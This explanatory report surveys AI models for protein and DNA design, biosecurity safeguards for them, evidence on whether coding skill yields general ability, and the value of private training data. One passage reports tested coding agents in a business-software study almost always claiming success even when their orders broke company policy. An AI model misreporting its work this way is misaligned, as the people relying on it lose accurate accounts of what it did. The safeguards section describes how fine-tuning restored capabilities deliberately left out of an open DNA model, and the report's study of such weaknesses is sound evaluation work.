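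Newer firms have started with software verification. &Truth, founded in early 2026, raised $70 million in October to check code in many programming languages with tools built on Lean (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). A month later, the London startup Sequent raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Its backers include the fund of Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). So investors still see room for specialists in verification, even after Anthropic's entry. &Truth plans to give away its basic libraries, as Axiom has done, and will have to make money from what it builds on top of them.

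## Biology companies: models of proteins and genomes

No program can check a designed protein as reliably as Lean checks a proof, so claims about biology models rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. The weakest is a good score on a benchmark of known molecules. A laboratory test showing that a molecule designed by the model works is stronger, and evidence that a drug developed from that molecule helps patients is the strongest. By late 2026 the leading developers had good benchmark scores and several had laboratory successes, but there was still little evidence from patients.

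### Proteins and DNA as text

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, and biologists write each as a letter. DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. A neural network can therefore learn from protein or DNA sequences much as a language model learns from code, usually with one letter per token.

It can learn to predict the next letter, or it can learn to fill in letters that the training program has hidden, using the letters on both sides. For this masked training, the loss is

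*loss* = −average of log *p*(correct letter), over the hidden positions

A model that gives all 20 amino acids equal probability has a loss of 3.0, while one that gives the correct amino acid a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

Predicting hidden amino acids is useful training because mutations that ruin an important protein tend to die out, so the surviving sequences contain clues about what works. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 10 attracts a negatively charged one at position 80. In related species where the charge at position 10 has flipped, the charge at position 80 has often flipped too. A model has to learn such pairs to predict hidden amino acids well, although nobody labeled them.

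The pairs also carry information about shape. When a protein folds, distant parts of its chain touch, and its shape largely determines what it can attach to. Meta's ESMFold takes what a protein language model has computed about each amino acid and turns it into coordinates for the atoms. According to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, the language model was trained on about 60 million sequences. The folding part was trained on measured structures and about 13 million structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

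A structure predictor lets designers estimate whether a new protein would fit its target before they pay to make it. Anthropic tested several predictors as filters on 3,532 older designs, 391 of which had attached to their targets in the laboratory. The combination of ESMFold2 and Protenix v2 was best at picking out those 391.

The largest biology models are small compared with a general lab's models, but not compared with a coding specialist's. The biggest version of Evo 2, a DNA model, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly half as many as Poolside's Laguna M.1, and would cost about $3 million to $13 million at the GPU prices used earlier for M.1. Most of the sequence data is public, but measurements of what a protein does are scarce and expensive. A coding company can sell to millions of programmers, while a protein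 company sells mainly to drug makers, and many academic researchers expect their software to be free.

### ESM3 and EvolutionaryScale

Alexander Rives and other former Meta researchers launched EvolutionaryScale in June 2024 with $142 million. Fortune (2024) reported that they planned to give academics open versions of their model, ESM3, and sell a commercial version. Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* reports that the company trained the model on 2.78 billion proteins, using about 10²⁴ computing operations. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, according to the directory page *EvolutionaryScale*.

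ESM3 applies masked training to a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Software converts the local shape around each amino acid into a token from a fixed list, and keywords describe the function. The training program hides some tokens from each description. Depending on what is hidden, the model has to predict the structure from the sequence or propose a sequence that would fold into a given structure. To design a protein, a researcher supplies the parts that matter and the model fills in the rest over many steps.

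EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design new versions of green fluorescent protein, which glows in some jellyfish and which biologists use to mark cells. The team gave the model a few amino acids and part of the structure needed for the chemical reaction behind the glow. About 17 of the 88 designs in the first round fluoresced measurably, according to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*. The team started the second round from a design that was very different from natural versions but about 50 times dimmer. That round produced a much brighter protein, esmGFP, which shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*.

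This is a laboratory success, since most random changes on that scale would destroy the protein. People also had to carry out two rounds of measurement and choose between candidates. EvolutionaryScale described the result as equivalent to simulating 500 million years of evolution. That figure is an estimate of how long nature would take to produce such a different protein, and the model did not simulate evolution.

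In November 2025, about 17 months after EvolutionaryScale launched, its team joined Biohub, a nonprofit research organization founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, and Rives became Biohub's head of science, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025). In May 2026 Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, the structure predictor ESMFold2, and an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. The company had planned to sell protein models, but its team now gives them away, so others have to compete with free models.

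### Evo 2, an open model of genomes

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. The institute released the model's code and weights in February 2025 and published the work in *Nature* a year later. Evo 2 learns by predicting the next DNA base. Its training used about 9 trillion bases from more than 128,000 genomes and mixed DNA samples, and took months on over 2,000 H100 GPUs, according to Particle.news' *Evo 2, an Open DNA Foundation Model, Debuts in Nature*.

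Evo 2's context window holds a million bases. Long windows matter because a stretch of DNA can control a gene hundreds of thousands of bases away. Attention over such distances would take a great deal of compute, so Evo 2 replaces much of it with convolutions, learned filters whose computation grows far more slowly with length. Anyone can inspect and test Arc's long-context method, unlike Magic's, which the company has kept secret.

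Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without ever training on labeled mutations. Researchers compare the probability the model gives to the DNA with and without the change:

*score* = log *P*(changed sequence) − log *P*(normal sequence)

If the model assigns the normal sequence 100 times the probability of the mutated one, the score is −4.6, which suggests that evolution has tended to remove such changes. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2026) reports that this method works for BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and for disease-causing mutations outside protein-coding DNA. Particle.news reports over 90% accuracy on BRCA1.

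Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. If four in five of the tested mutations were harmless, a program that always answered "harmless" would be right 80% of the time. Still, Evo 2 makes its predictions from raw DNA, and its score is good benchmark evidence. A doctor would also want to know how often it is right about mutations that nobody has classified yet.

Evo 2 can also generate DNA, including sequences as long as a mitochondrial or small bacterial genome. These are harder to judge because a sequence can resemble natural DNA in every measurable way and still fail inside a cell.

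Evo 2 is free to use apart from the cost of computing. A company that wants to sell a DNA model therefore has to offer better predictions, or laboratory evidence that Evo 2 lacks.

### Chai Discovery and antibody design

Antibodies are immune proteins that attach to specific sites on other molecules, and many of the best-selling drugs are antibodies. Finding a new one usually takes months of immunizing animals or screening millions of random molecules, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch* (2025). The institute, at the University of Washington, has its own model for designing antibodies, RFantibody.

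Chai Discovery, founded in San Francisco in March 2024, started out in the offices of OpenAI, one of its investors. Its paper *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes the company's second model, Chai-2. A user picks a target protein and up to four amino acids on its surface where the antibody should attach. Chai-2 keeps a standard antibody frame and designs the loops that touch the target. Another model ranks the designs, and a laboratory makes and tests at most 20 of them. The process takes about two weeks.

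Chai's team tried this on 52 proteins for which the main public database had no antibody, and found at least one working antibody for 26 of them. Earlier methods rarely succeeded more than once in a thousand designs. The team also designed miniproteins, which are smaller, simpler and easier to design than antibodies. The table compares these results with earlier and later work.

| Model and type of design | Targets | Designs tested | Designs that attached |
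|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2, two-part antibody fragments | 43 | 496 | 68 (14%) |
| Chai-2, nanobodies (single-part fragments) | 18 | 205 | 41 (20%) |
| Chai-2, miniproteins | 5 | 111 | 75 (68%) |
| RFdiffusion (2023), miniproteins | 5 | 95 per target | 19% |
| ESMFold2, miniproteins | 5 | – | 36–88% |
| ESMFold2, antibody fragments | 5 | – | 15–29% |
| GPT-6.2 with specialist models, miniproteins | 5 | 322 | 35 (11%) |

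The average hit rate conceals large differences between targets. Chai's team tested about 11.5 two-part fragments per target. If each had had an independent 13.7% chance, the share of targets with at least one hit would have been

1 − (1 − 0.137)^11.5 = 82%

The actual share was 49%. Some proteins were evidently easy for Chai-2 and others close to impossible, so a drug company can't count on one hit in seven for its own target. The team also tested only proteins that suppliers had in stock and that were known to attach to some other protein, which may have excluded harder cases.

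A hit means only that the instrument detected attachment. Chemists measure its strength by the dissociation constant *K*, the concentration at which half the target sites are occupied. At concentration *c*, the occupied share is

*c* / (*c* + *K*)

The best two-part fragment against CCL2, a protein involved in heart disease and cancer, had a *K* of 3,300 nanomolar. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, it would occupy 0.3% of the sites. A fragment with a *K* of 0.1 nanomolar, in the range that many drugs need, would occupy 99%. Several of Chai-2's miniproteins bound that strongly, but the antibodies shown in the report were weaker. Chai's researchers had not yet confirmed that the designs attached in the intended place.

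Their second paper, *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision*, addressed some of this. It covers full-length antibodies, the form that most antibody drugs take, and reports that more than 86% of them had properties, such as stability, comparable to those of existing treatments.

The drug company GSK ran the most convincing test of Chai's model. Christopher Austin, a research head at GSK, read the first paper in September 2025 and did not believe it, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026). GSK then chose several targets, received only sequences from Chai, and made and tested the proteins in its own laboratory. It found working designs for every target and signed a contract on October 9, 2026. GSK had picked targets it thought the model could handle, and the number of designs it tested is not public. But Chai had no control over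 the measurements, so this is better evidence than a developer's own report.

Chai has since introduced a third model, Chai-3, but claims about its performance are inconsistent. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Pfizer Licenses Chai Discovery’s AI Platform for Drug Research* reports that Chai-3 doubles the earlier success rate, while Quartz (2026) reported that it halves the failure rate. Given Chai-2's overall success rate of 15.5%, doubling it would give 31%, while halving the failure rate would give a success rate of about 58%.

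Chai sells only its models, including versions trained on a customer's own data, and does not develop drugs. By October 2026 it had about 40 employees and six partners: GSK, Eli Lilly, Pfizer, Novartis, argenx and Bristol Myers Squibb. In July it raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion, nearly three times its value seven months earlier, according to *Chai Discovery raises $400M as AI drug discovery booms* (Dina, 2026).

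Chai's lead over free models may already be small. Eleven months after Chai-2, Biohub reported similar or better hit rates with the open model ESMFold2. Biohub's five targets were well studied, such as PD-L1, and already have antibody drugs, so the comparison favors ESMFold2. Chai-3 may also have moved ahead again. Still, a drug company can now try a strong open model before it pays for a private one.

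General AI labs also compete with these companies. Anthropic has used Claude agents to search DNA databases for new enzymes, and in November 2026 OpenAI published results on protein design with GPT-6 models under a title that includes the phrase "Beyond Specialized Models". GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of miniproteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialist models then supplied the sequences and chose which designs to test, so the 11% hit rate is partly due to them, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out. In a separate test, GPT-6.2 rewrote the loops of six existing nanobodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions still attached. Changing a working molecule is much easier than designing one from scratch. OpenAI notes that hit rates also depend on how strictly a team filters its designs and what it counts as attachment, a caveat that applies to every row of the table.

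### Isomorphic Labs and the evidence from patients

Isomorphic Labs, a London company that grew out of Google DeepMind, develops drugs with its own models. In February 2026 it published a 27-page report on IsoDDE, its drug design system. IsoDDE predicts how a protein fits together with a drug molecule or an antibody, how strongly they attach, and where on a protein a drug could attach. According to Patsnap Synapse, Isomorphic says IsoDDE's success rate at predicting the structure of both protein–drug and antibody combinations is more than double that of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 model.

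These are benchmark results. Scientific American reported that outside scientists considered IsoDDE a major advance but can only guess how it works, because Isomorphic has kept the method private. Chai-2's structure predictor doubled its predecessor's rate of highly accurate antibody predictions, from 17% to 34%, but still missed that standard about two-thirds of the time.

Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, more than three times Chai's total funding. It planned to spend the money on IsoDDE and its own drug candidates (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Dubach (2026) reports that the company was aiming for its first clinical candidates in late 2026, and that US regulators had approved no AI-discovered drug by February 2026. Eli Lilly already sold baricitinib when BenevolentAI's researchers proposed it for COVID-19, so it does not count as an AI-discovered drug.

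Other companies are already testing drugs in patients. Iambic Therapeutics, which combines its models with automated laboratories, has a cancer drug in phase 1, the stage that mainly tests safety and dosage. It hopes to start a trial in 2027 that would support an application for approval, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026). When Iambic went public in October, investors valued it at a little over $800 million, about a fifth of Chai's valuation, although Chai has no molecule in trials. Investors seem to value the prospect of selling models to the whole industry more than one early drug.

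Faster design alone saves only a small part of the time needed to develop a drug. Chai's founders hope to cut discovery from nine months to nine days. If a drug takes ten years from first idea to approval, that would shorten the process by about 7%. Molecules that fail less often in people would help more, but only trials can show whether the models provide them. Exscientia also designed a compound unusually fast, and its partner dropped the compound after the first trial.

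### Whether larger models keep improving

Chai's founders argue that drug design follows the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more data and computing eventually beat methods built on human expertise. *Chai Discovery’s Bitter Lesson*, a page by Chai investor Sequoia Capital, cites the rise in hit rates from under 0.1% to 16%. But those figures compare Chai-2 with different methods from other groups, so they don't isolate the effect of more data and computing.

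OpenAI developed GPT-4b micro, a protein model, with the longevity company Retro Biosciences. During this work, its researchers found that larger models trained on more data improved predictably, both at predicting sequences and on protein benchmarks. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, they caution that such computer tests are "often of limited value", because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

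Other results show that the gains from larger models can run out. In the public rankings of ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of mutated proteins, Meta's older ESM-2 models improve up to 650 million parameters, but the versions with 3 billion and 15 billion score slightly lower. This is probably because natural sequences reflect ancestry as well as function. A very large model can get better at predicting which letters a family of species happens to share without getting better at judging whether an unusual mutation would do harm. Arc has also released a version of Evo 2 with 20 billion parameters that, according to the documentation for *Evo 2*, performs as well as the 40-billion-parameter version at twice the speed. Better training apparently made up for its smaller size.

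The GPT-6 results suggest the opposite, at least for general models. On MotifBench, which tests whether a model can build a protein around a given structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below the specialist RFdiffusion. A newer internal OpenAI model met the benchmark's requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. OpenAI has not said how much of the gain came from model size, and no laboratory has tested those designs.

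A controlled experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data and test equal numbers of their designs in a laboratory. A team would have to test about 1,400 designs from each model to distinguish a hit rate of 16% from one of 20% with ordinary statistical confidence. That is twice the number of antibodies in Chai's first paper. The cost of such an experiment helps explain why developers rely on benchmarks instead.

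### Safeguards against misuse

A model that helps design medicines could also help someone design a harmful protein or alter a dangerous microbe. Arc's researchers tried to reduce this risk by excluding viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. As a result, the model is much less useful for work on those viruses, including vaccines.

Open weights weaken this protection because anyone who has them can continue the training on other data. Black, Hanke and colleagues tested this with Evo 2 in 2025 and found that further training restored some of the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore means that misuse takes more skill and effort, but it cannot prevent misuse. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Chai and Isomorphic keep their models private, so they can choose their customers and cut off access, but outside researchers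 cannot check the models for dangers.

Restrictions on biology models also don't cover general-purpose ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein design work. OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous requests so that SecureBio could measure the model's underlying ability. Such an agent can operate specialist software for a user who isn't trained to use it, so a safety test of a protein model on its own may underestimate the risk.

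Screening DNA orders can stop a dangerous sequence after a model has designed it. A sequence can do no harm until someone makes it, and most laboratories order their DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks apply whichever model produced the sequence, including models with open weights. However, not every supplier screens, and a new design may not resemble any known dangerous sequence. Screening programs will increasingly have to predict what a sequence does, which is a task for the same kinds of model. Legally requiring all suppliers to screen would probably reduce the risk more than limiting any single model, but countries would need to agree on the requirement to stop buyers from going to the suppliers with the weakest checks.

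## Does skill at coding lead to general intelligence?

Poolside and Magic both regarded code as a route to AGI, but for different reasons. In its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside argues that code is "the most general medium for expressing and verifying solutions to structured problems", so a model that masters coding as an agent should be able to go on to other knowledge work.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Magic's Eric Steinberger argues that a great automated software engineer could do every job at Magic, including the research, and so could improve its own successors. He calls it the "minimum viable AGI, because then it creates everything else".

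These arguments combine three claims: practice with code improves other kinds of reasoning, a model that can write and run programs can do almost anything on a computer, and automated programmers will build a generally intelligent system. Each could be true without the others. For example, a model might learn nothing about medicine from code and still be able to train another model on medical texts.

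### Code in pre-training

The cleanest way to test whether code improves other reasoning is to train similar models on different amounts of it. In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025, first released in 2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Models trained first on equal parts code and text, then mostly on text, scored 8.2% higher on reasoning in ordinary language than models trained only on text. This is a relative gain, for example from 40% to 43.3%.

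The effect on reasoning depended on the share of code in the training data. When the team trained small models from scratch on fixed mixtures, 25% code gave the best reasoning scores, 3.4% above text alone. A model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the text-only one. Factual knowledge declined at lower shares of code, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%.

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of 10 trillion tokens and reached a less favorable result. The team separated pure code, meaning programs without comments or explanations, from mixtures of code and prose. The bare `median` function would be pure code, while a web page that explains medians, works through an example and then gives the function would be a mixture. They trained models on data with and without the pure code, keeping the mixtures in both datasets.

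The models trained with pure code were better at programming but scored 14.4% lower on average in mathematics. The drop was larger on harder problems. Scores hardly changed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but fell by 23% on MATH and by 47% on OlympiadBench. Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning, PIQA and HellaSwag, fell by about 2%.

Zhao and colleagues think, plausibly, that the earlier gains came largely from mixed material, since Aryabumi's team had counted formats such as Markdown and HTML as code. But the new experiment kept the total number of tokens fixed, so the models without pure code saw more of everything else, including mathematics. The result therefore shows that pure code is a poor use of limited training tokens if the goal is hard mathematics, but not that code damages reasoning.

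Clear structure in the training text may matter more than code itself. Zhao's team took a classifier trained to recognize code and used it to select mathematical texts with clearly laid out steps. When these texts replaced some of the other mathematics in the training data, mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average, while coding scores fell by only about 1%.

Other experiments also found gains in some skills and losses in others. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that more code improved performance on arithmetic and tasks with formally structured answers, but could harm it on purely linguistic and factual tasks. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), which is unrelated to the company, models with a billion parameters got worse at physical reasoning as the share of code rose from 25% to 45%. The correlation between the share of code and the score was −0.94 on HellaSwag and −0.77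 on PIQA. Scores on a test of social reasoning tended to rise, with a correlation of 0.51. The study compared only three shares of code, and a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how large.

### Poolside's own trade-offs

Poolside saw similar trade-offs in its trial of AutoMixer, its data-mixing tool. These are the changes from the hand-made mixture, for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens:

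| Benchmark | Subject | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Short programs | +43% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | +39% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | +41% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +25% |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | +5% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | −0.9% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | −1.3% |
| WinoGrande | Resolving ambiguous pronouns | −1.4% |
| ARC-C | School science questions | −6.8% |

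AutoMixer optimized for HumanEval+ but did not use LiveCodeBench, so the gain on LiveCodeBench suggests a real improvement in coding. The gains in mathematics are harder to explain because AutoMixer could adjust more than 50 groups of data at once, including mathematical texts. The small losses on PIQA and HellaSwag are consistent with the losses in Zhao's experiment.

Poolside also compared the XS.2 base model with other open base models of similar size. The scores are in percent.

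| Benchmark | Laguna XS.2 | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.3 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 18.1 |
| MultiPL-E | 58.4 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 45.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 53.8 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 44.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting inputs | 61.9 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 54.7 |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 71.7 | 71.9 | 63.4 | 60.0 |
| MATH | 58.8 | 60.0 | 82.9 | 38.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.0 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 47.5 |

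XS.2 led on the three tests that involve writing code. In CRUXEval, the model is given a finished program and must predict what it will return, or find an input that would produce a given result. This is closer to general reasoning, and XS.2 trailed Qwen3.5 on it. XS.2 was also almost ten points behind Qwen3.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

The comparison shows that a model can lead its peers at writing code without leading them at other tasks. It cannot show that training on code caused the weaker scores, because the four models also differ in design, training data and length of training. Some of the rivals' scores also come from their makers' reports. Testing whether code was the cause would require models that differ only in the share of code in their training data.

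### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Poolside expected much of its progress to come from reinforcement learning on code, so pre-training experiments test only part of its argument. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 tasks in code repositories and 700 command-line tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects can take an agent many hours, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one.

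Before this training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. It would leave out a requirement, break something that used to work, or test only the cases its code already handled. After training, it made these mistakes less often. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new facts about programming. Such a habit could be useful in many jobs, but all six benchmarks consist of coding or command-line work, so the experiment does not show that it carries over to anything else.

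An experiment in the opposite direction suggests that such habits need not come from code. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a version of Qwen3.5 on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports gains on all five outside evaluations.

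If long tasks of any kind teach a model to keep track of requirements and check its work, code is just one source of practice, though a convenient one because computers can score it easily. There is still little evidence for this. Ritchie and colleagues trained one model once and did not compare training on office work with an equal amount of training on coding. Their model also began by imitating 3,000 recorded sessions from Kimi K2.6, so it may have copied some of its new habits from those sessions. Both teams work at Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if such tasks prove valuable.

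Earlier experiments with shorter problems had mixed results. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on code improved programming but hurt mathematics, especially when training started from a base model. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on algorithmic puzzles improved in algebra (+29.1%) and geometry (+22.3%). *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other fields improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but helped little with logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables.

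Reinforcement learning on code may make a model with broad pre-training more capable in many fields, probably by helping it use the mathematics, code and science it has already learned. It is unlikely to supply knowledge the model never had.

### Using code to do other work

Being able to program can help a model even if code teaches it nothing about law or accounting. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes code as a "universal medium" for reasoning and action. Most office work takes place in software, and a coding agent can write a new tool when it lacks one. If asked for the typical salary in each department, it could query the staff database, write a `median` function and produce a spreadsheet.

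In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested this in Odoo, a program companies use to manage sales, stock and staff. They set up a fictional company and gave an agent database access but little documentation. One task was to supply 70 chairs to two customers on time, keep a 25% profit margin and spend as little as possible on parts. On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or finding the cheapest supplier, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80%. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 both began to fail as the number of constraints grew.

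Some failures came from code that did not match the rule. Told to buy only from American suppliers, the agent looked for names containing words such as "American" or "Northern", although the database had a field for the country. In another case, it assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a refrigerator, searched for a location that did not exist, and concluded that someone had thrown the boards away. The agent almost always reported success. The software returned an error when a command was malformed, but not when an order broke company policy.

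Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are more than a year old, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The lack of feedback is a more lasting problem, because even a better model cannot learn from undetected mistakes.

More recent agents did well on a research problem in robotics that gave them plenty of feedback. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, gave agents 28 simulated environments where a robot had to push, stack, pack or pour objects. An agent could spend up to $20 on experiments in each environment, then had to submit a program that controlled the robot in 100 new situations without further help from a language model.

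Specialists had already built planners for 16 of the environments, and these succeeded 47% of the time. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 56% of the time, those by Claude Opus 5 82%, and those by GPT-6 Astra 95%. The agents measured how objects moved, tested unusual cases and revised their code. Opus 5 did much worse when it couldn't run its own experiments, even though it could read the simulator's source code.

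Laguna S 2.1 used code in a similar way to find its solution to the Erdős question. The skill may also transfer between subjects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use code on math problems also improved on questions about physics, biology, business and philosophy. Overall, the evidence that code gives a model a flexible way to work is stronger than the evidence that reading code makes it more intelligent.

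### The forecast that coders will build the rest

Steinberger's forecast could hold even if training on code does not improve a model's abilities in other subjects, since automated researchers could train a new model on whatever data it needed. But the forecast depends on several assumptions that transfer experiments cannot test.

One assumption is that AI progress is limited mainly by the supply of good researchers and engineers. If computing power is the tighter limit, a million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Poolside says it had the methods to rival frontier labs but lacked the chips. Better ideas could still reduce the computing power needed, but finding them also takes experiments.

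Steinberger is also betting, as he acknowledges, that a company like Magic can raise enough money to build AGI. If the cost is $100 billion, he says, Magic will not have the money. So even if automated coders build a general system, they may do so at a general lab rather than a specialist one.

The models would also have to work reliably for long periods and choose good research directions. Steinberger says most good research combines existing ideas, while the best also needs some conceptual leaps. A test suite can check whether a training program runs, but only expensive experiments can show whether a new idea was worth trying. Agents at Poolside already design and run some experiments, but people still choose most of the questions.

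Finally, Steinberger hopes that automated researchers will help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For that to work, people would have to trust the automated researchers, or be able to check their work, before alignment was solved.

### Objections and replies

Many valuable tasks have no obvious automatic check. A program can verify the average of two numbers, but not whether a manager handled a dispute well or a company chose the right strategy. A lab that relies on automatic checks may therefore produce a model that excels only at work that is easy to score.

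The reply is that people can write checks for more tasks than it might seem. Each of Ritchie's office tasks had a program that inspected the finished files and gave credit for every requirement met. Partial credit helps with hard tasks because it can show which attempts were better even when none fully succeeds. If a model fully succeeds in only 5% of attempts, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the model would then learn nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. Mehta and colleagues also cite work in which experts wrote lists of criteria for open-ended answers.

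This answers only part of the objection. Experts have to write the criteria, which costs money, and a model can satisfy all of them even when they omit what matters most. Some results, such as the effect of a business strategy, take years to appear. Better graders will probably extend reinforcement learning to much more office work, but without being as fast or as certain as a good test suite.

Another objection is that code contains little about the physical world or about people. The worse results on PIQA and HellaSwag support the claim about the physical world, but *The Magic Correlations* found slightly better social reasoning with more code. No major coding lab trains on code alone, and an agent can look up facts or run experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge.

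Merler's agents show that a model can achieve a lot by experimenting, at least in simulation. But on one task that involved sweeping small objects, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 3% of the time, compared with 44% when it could read the simulator's source code, so part of its difficulty was working out how the objects behaved. The simulator also reported every object's exact position, which a real robot would have to estimate from cameras and other sensors. Simulations can also be wrong, as A-Lab's trouble with LaMnO₃ shows.

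The third objection is that the best coding models come from general labs, whereas one might expect coding specialists to lead if coding were the best route to general ability. A defender could reply that the general labs have more money and have also trained heavily on code. Their lead is therefore weak evidence about whether coding skill contributes to general intelligence.

The evidence is more useful for judging whether a company should specialize, because broad training seems to improve coding as well. In Zhao's experiments, adding mathematical data raised scores on Codeforces programming-contest problems by 37%, and training Ritchie's model on office work improved its programming. A general lab can train on both coding and other data, then sell the resulting model for both kinds of work. Poolside and Magic may have been right that coding would be central to general AI, but general labs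 would then have just as much reason to invest in it.

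## How well private data protects a specialist lab

General labs can usually outspend a specialist on computing, but a specialist may have data that nobody else has. It can produce this data by running code, recording how customers use its product, or doing experiments. Supporters call such data a moat, an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy or buy. Maini argues that each experiment at Periodic Labs adds to a dataset that competitors "cannot buy or scrape".

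Even if competitors can't scrape the data, they may be able to get the same benefit in another way. Four questions help to judge how much protection a dataset gives:

1. Can a competitor make equivalent data?
2. Can it buy the data, or something close to it?
3. Can it learn what it needs from the outputs of a model trained on the data?
4. Can it do without the data?

One cheap way around the data is enough to remove most of the protection.

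### Making coding environments

Poolside built most of its training environments from public repositories, and other developers do the same. The *Beam* team used only real GitHub repositories for its software-engineering data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages, built mainly from commits and pull requests (proposed code changes).

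Researchers have also published large pools of environments. Most of the figures below come from *daVinci-Env* by Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who built the OpenSWE pool. The last column gives a model's score on SWE-bench Verified after training. The starting models differ, so the scores are only a rough guide to each pool's quality.

| Pool | Tasks | Repositories | Starting model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
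| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | – | – |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,600 | 10 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 34.4% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,300 | 3,500 | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | – | – |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | 12,800 | Qwen2.5-32B | 62.4% |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 (20,200 public) | 5,200 | Qwen3-30B | 64.0% |

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, also released more than 120,000 further tasks with installation instructions, but without ready-made containers.

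Building OpenSWE took 64 rented machines about two weeks and cost $891,000, or roughly $20 per environment. Fu's team spent another $576,000 having a model attempt the tasks and selecting those of useful difficulty. This left about 9,000 environments, at a total cost of $163 each. At $20 each, building as many environments as Poolside's 409,000 would cost about $8 million. That estimate is probably too low, since OpenSWE covers only Python and some of Poolside's tasks are more elaborate, but a general lab could easily afford several times as much.

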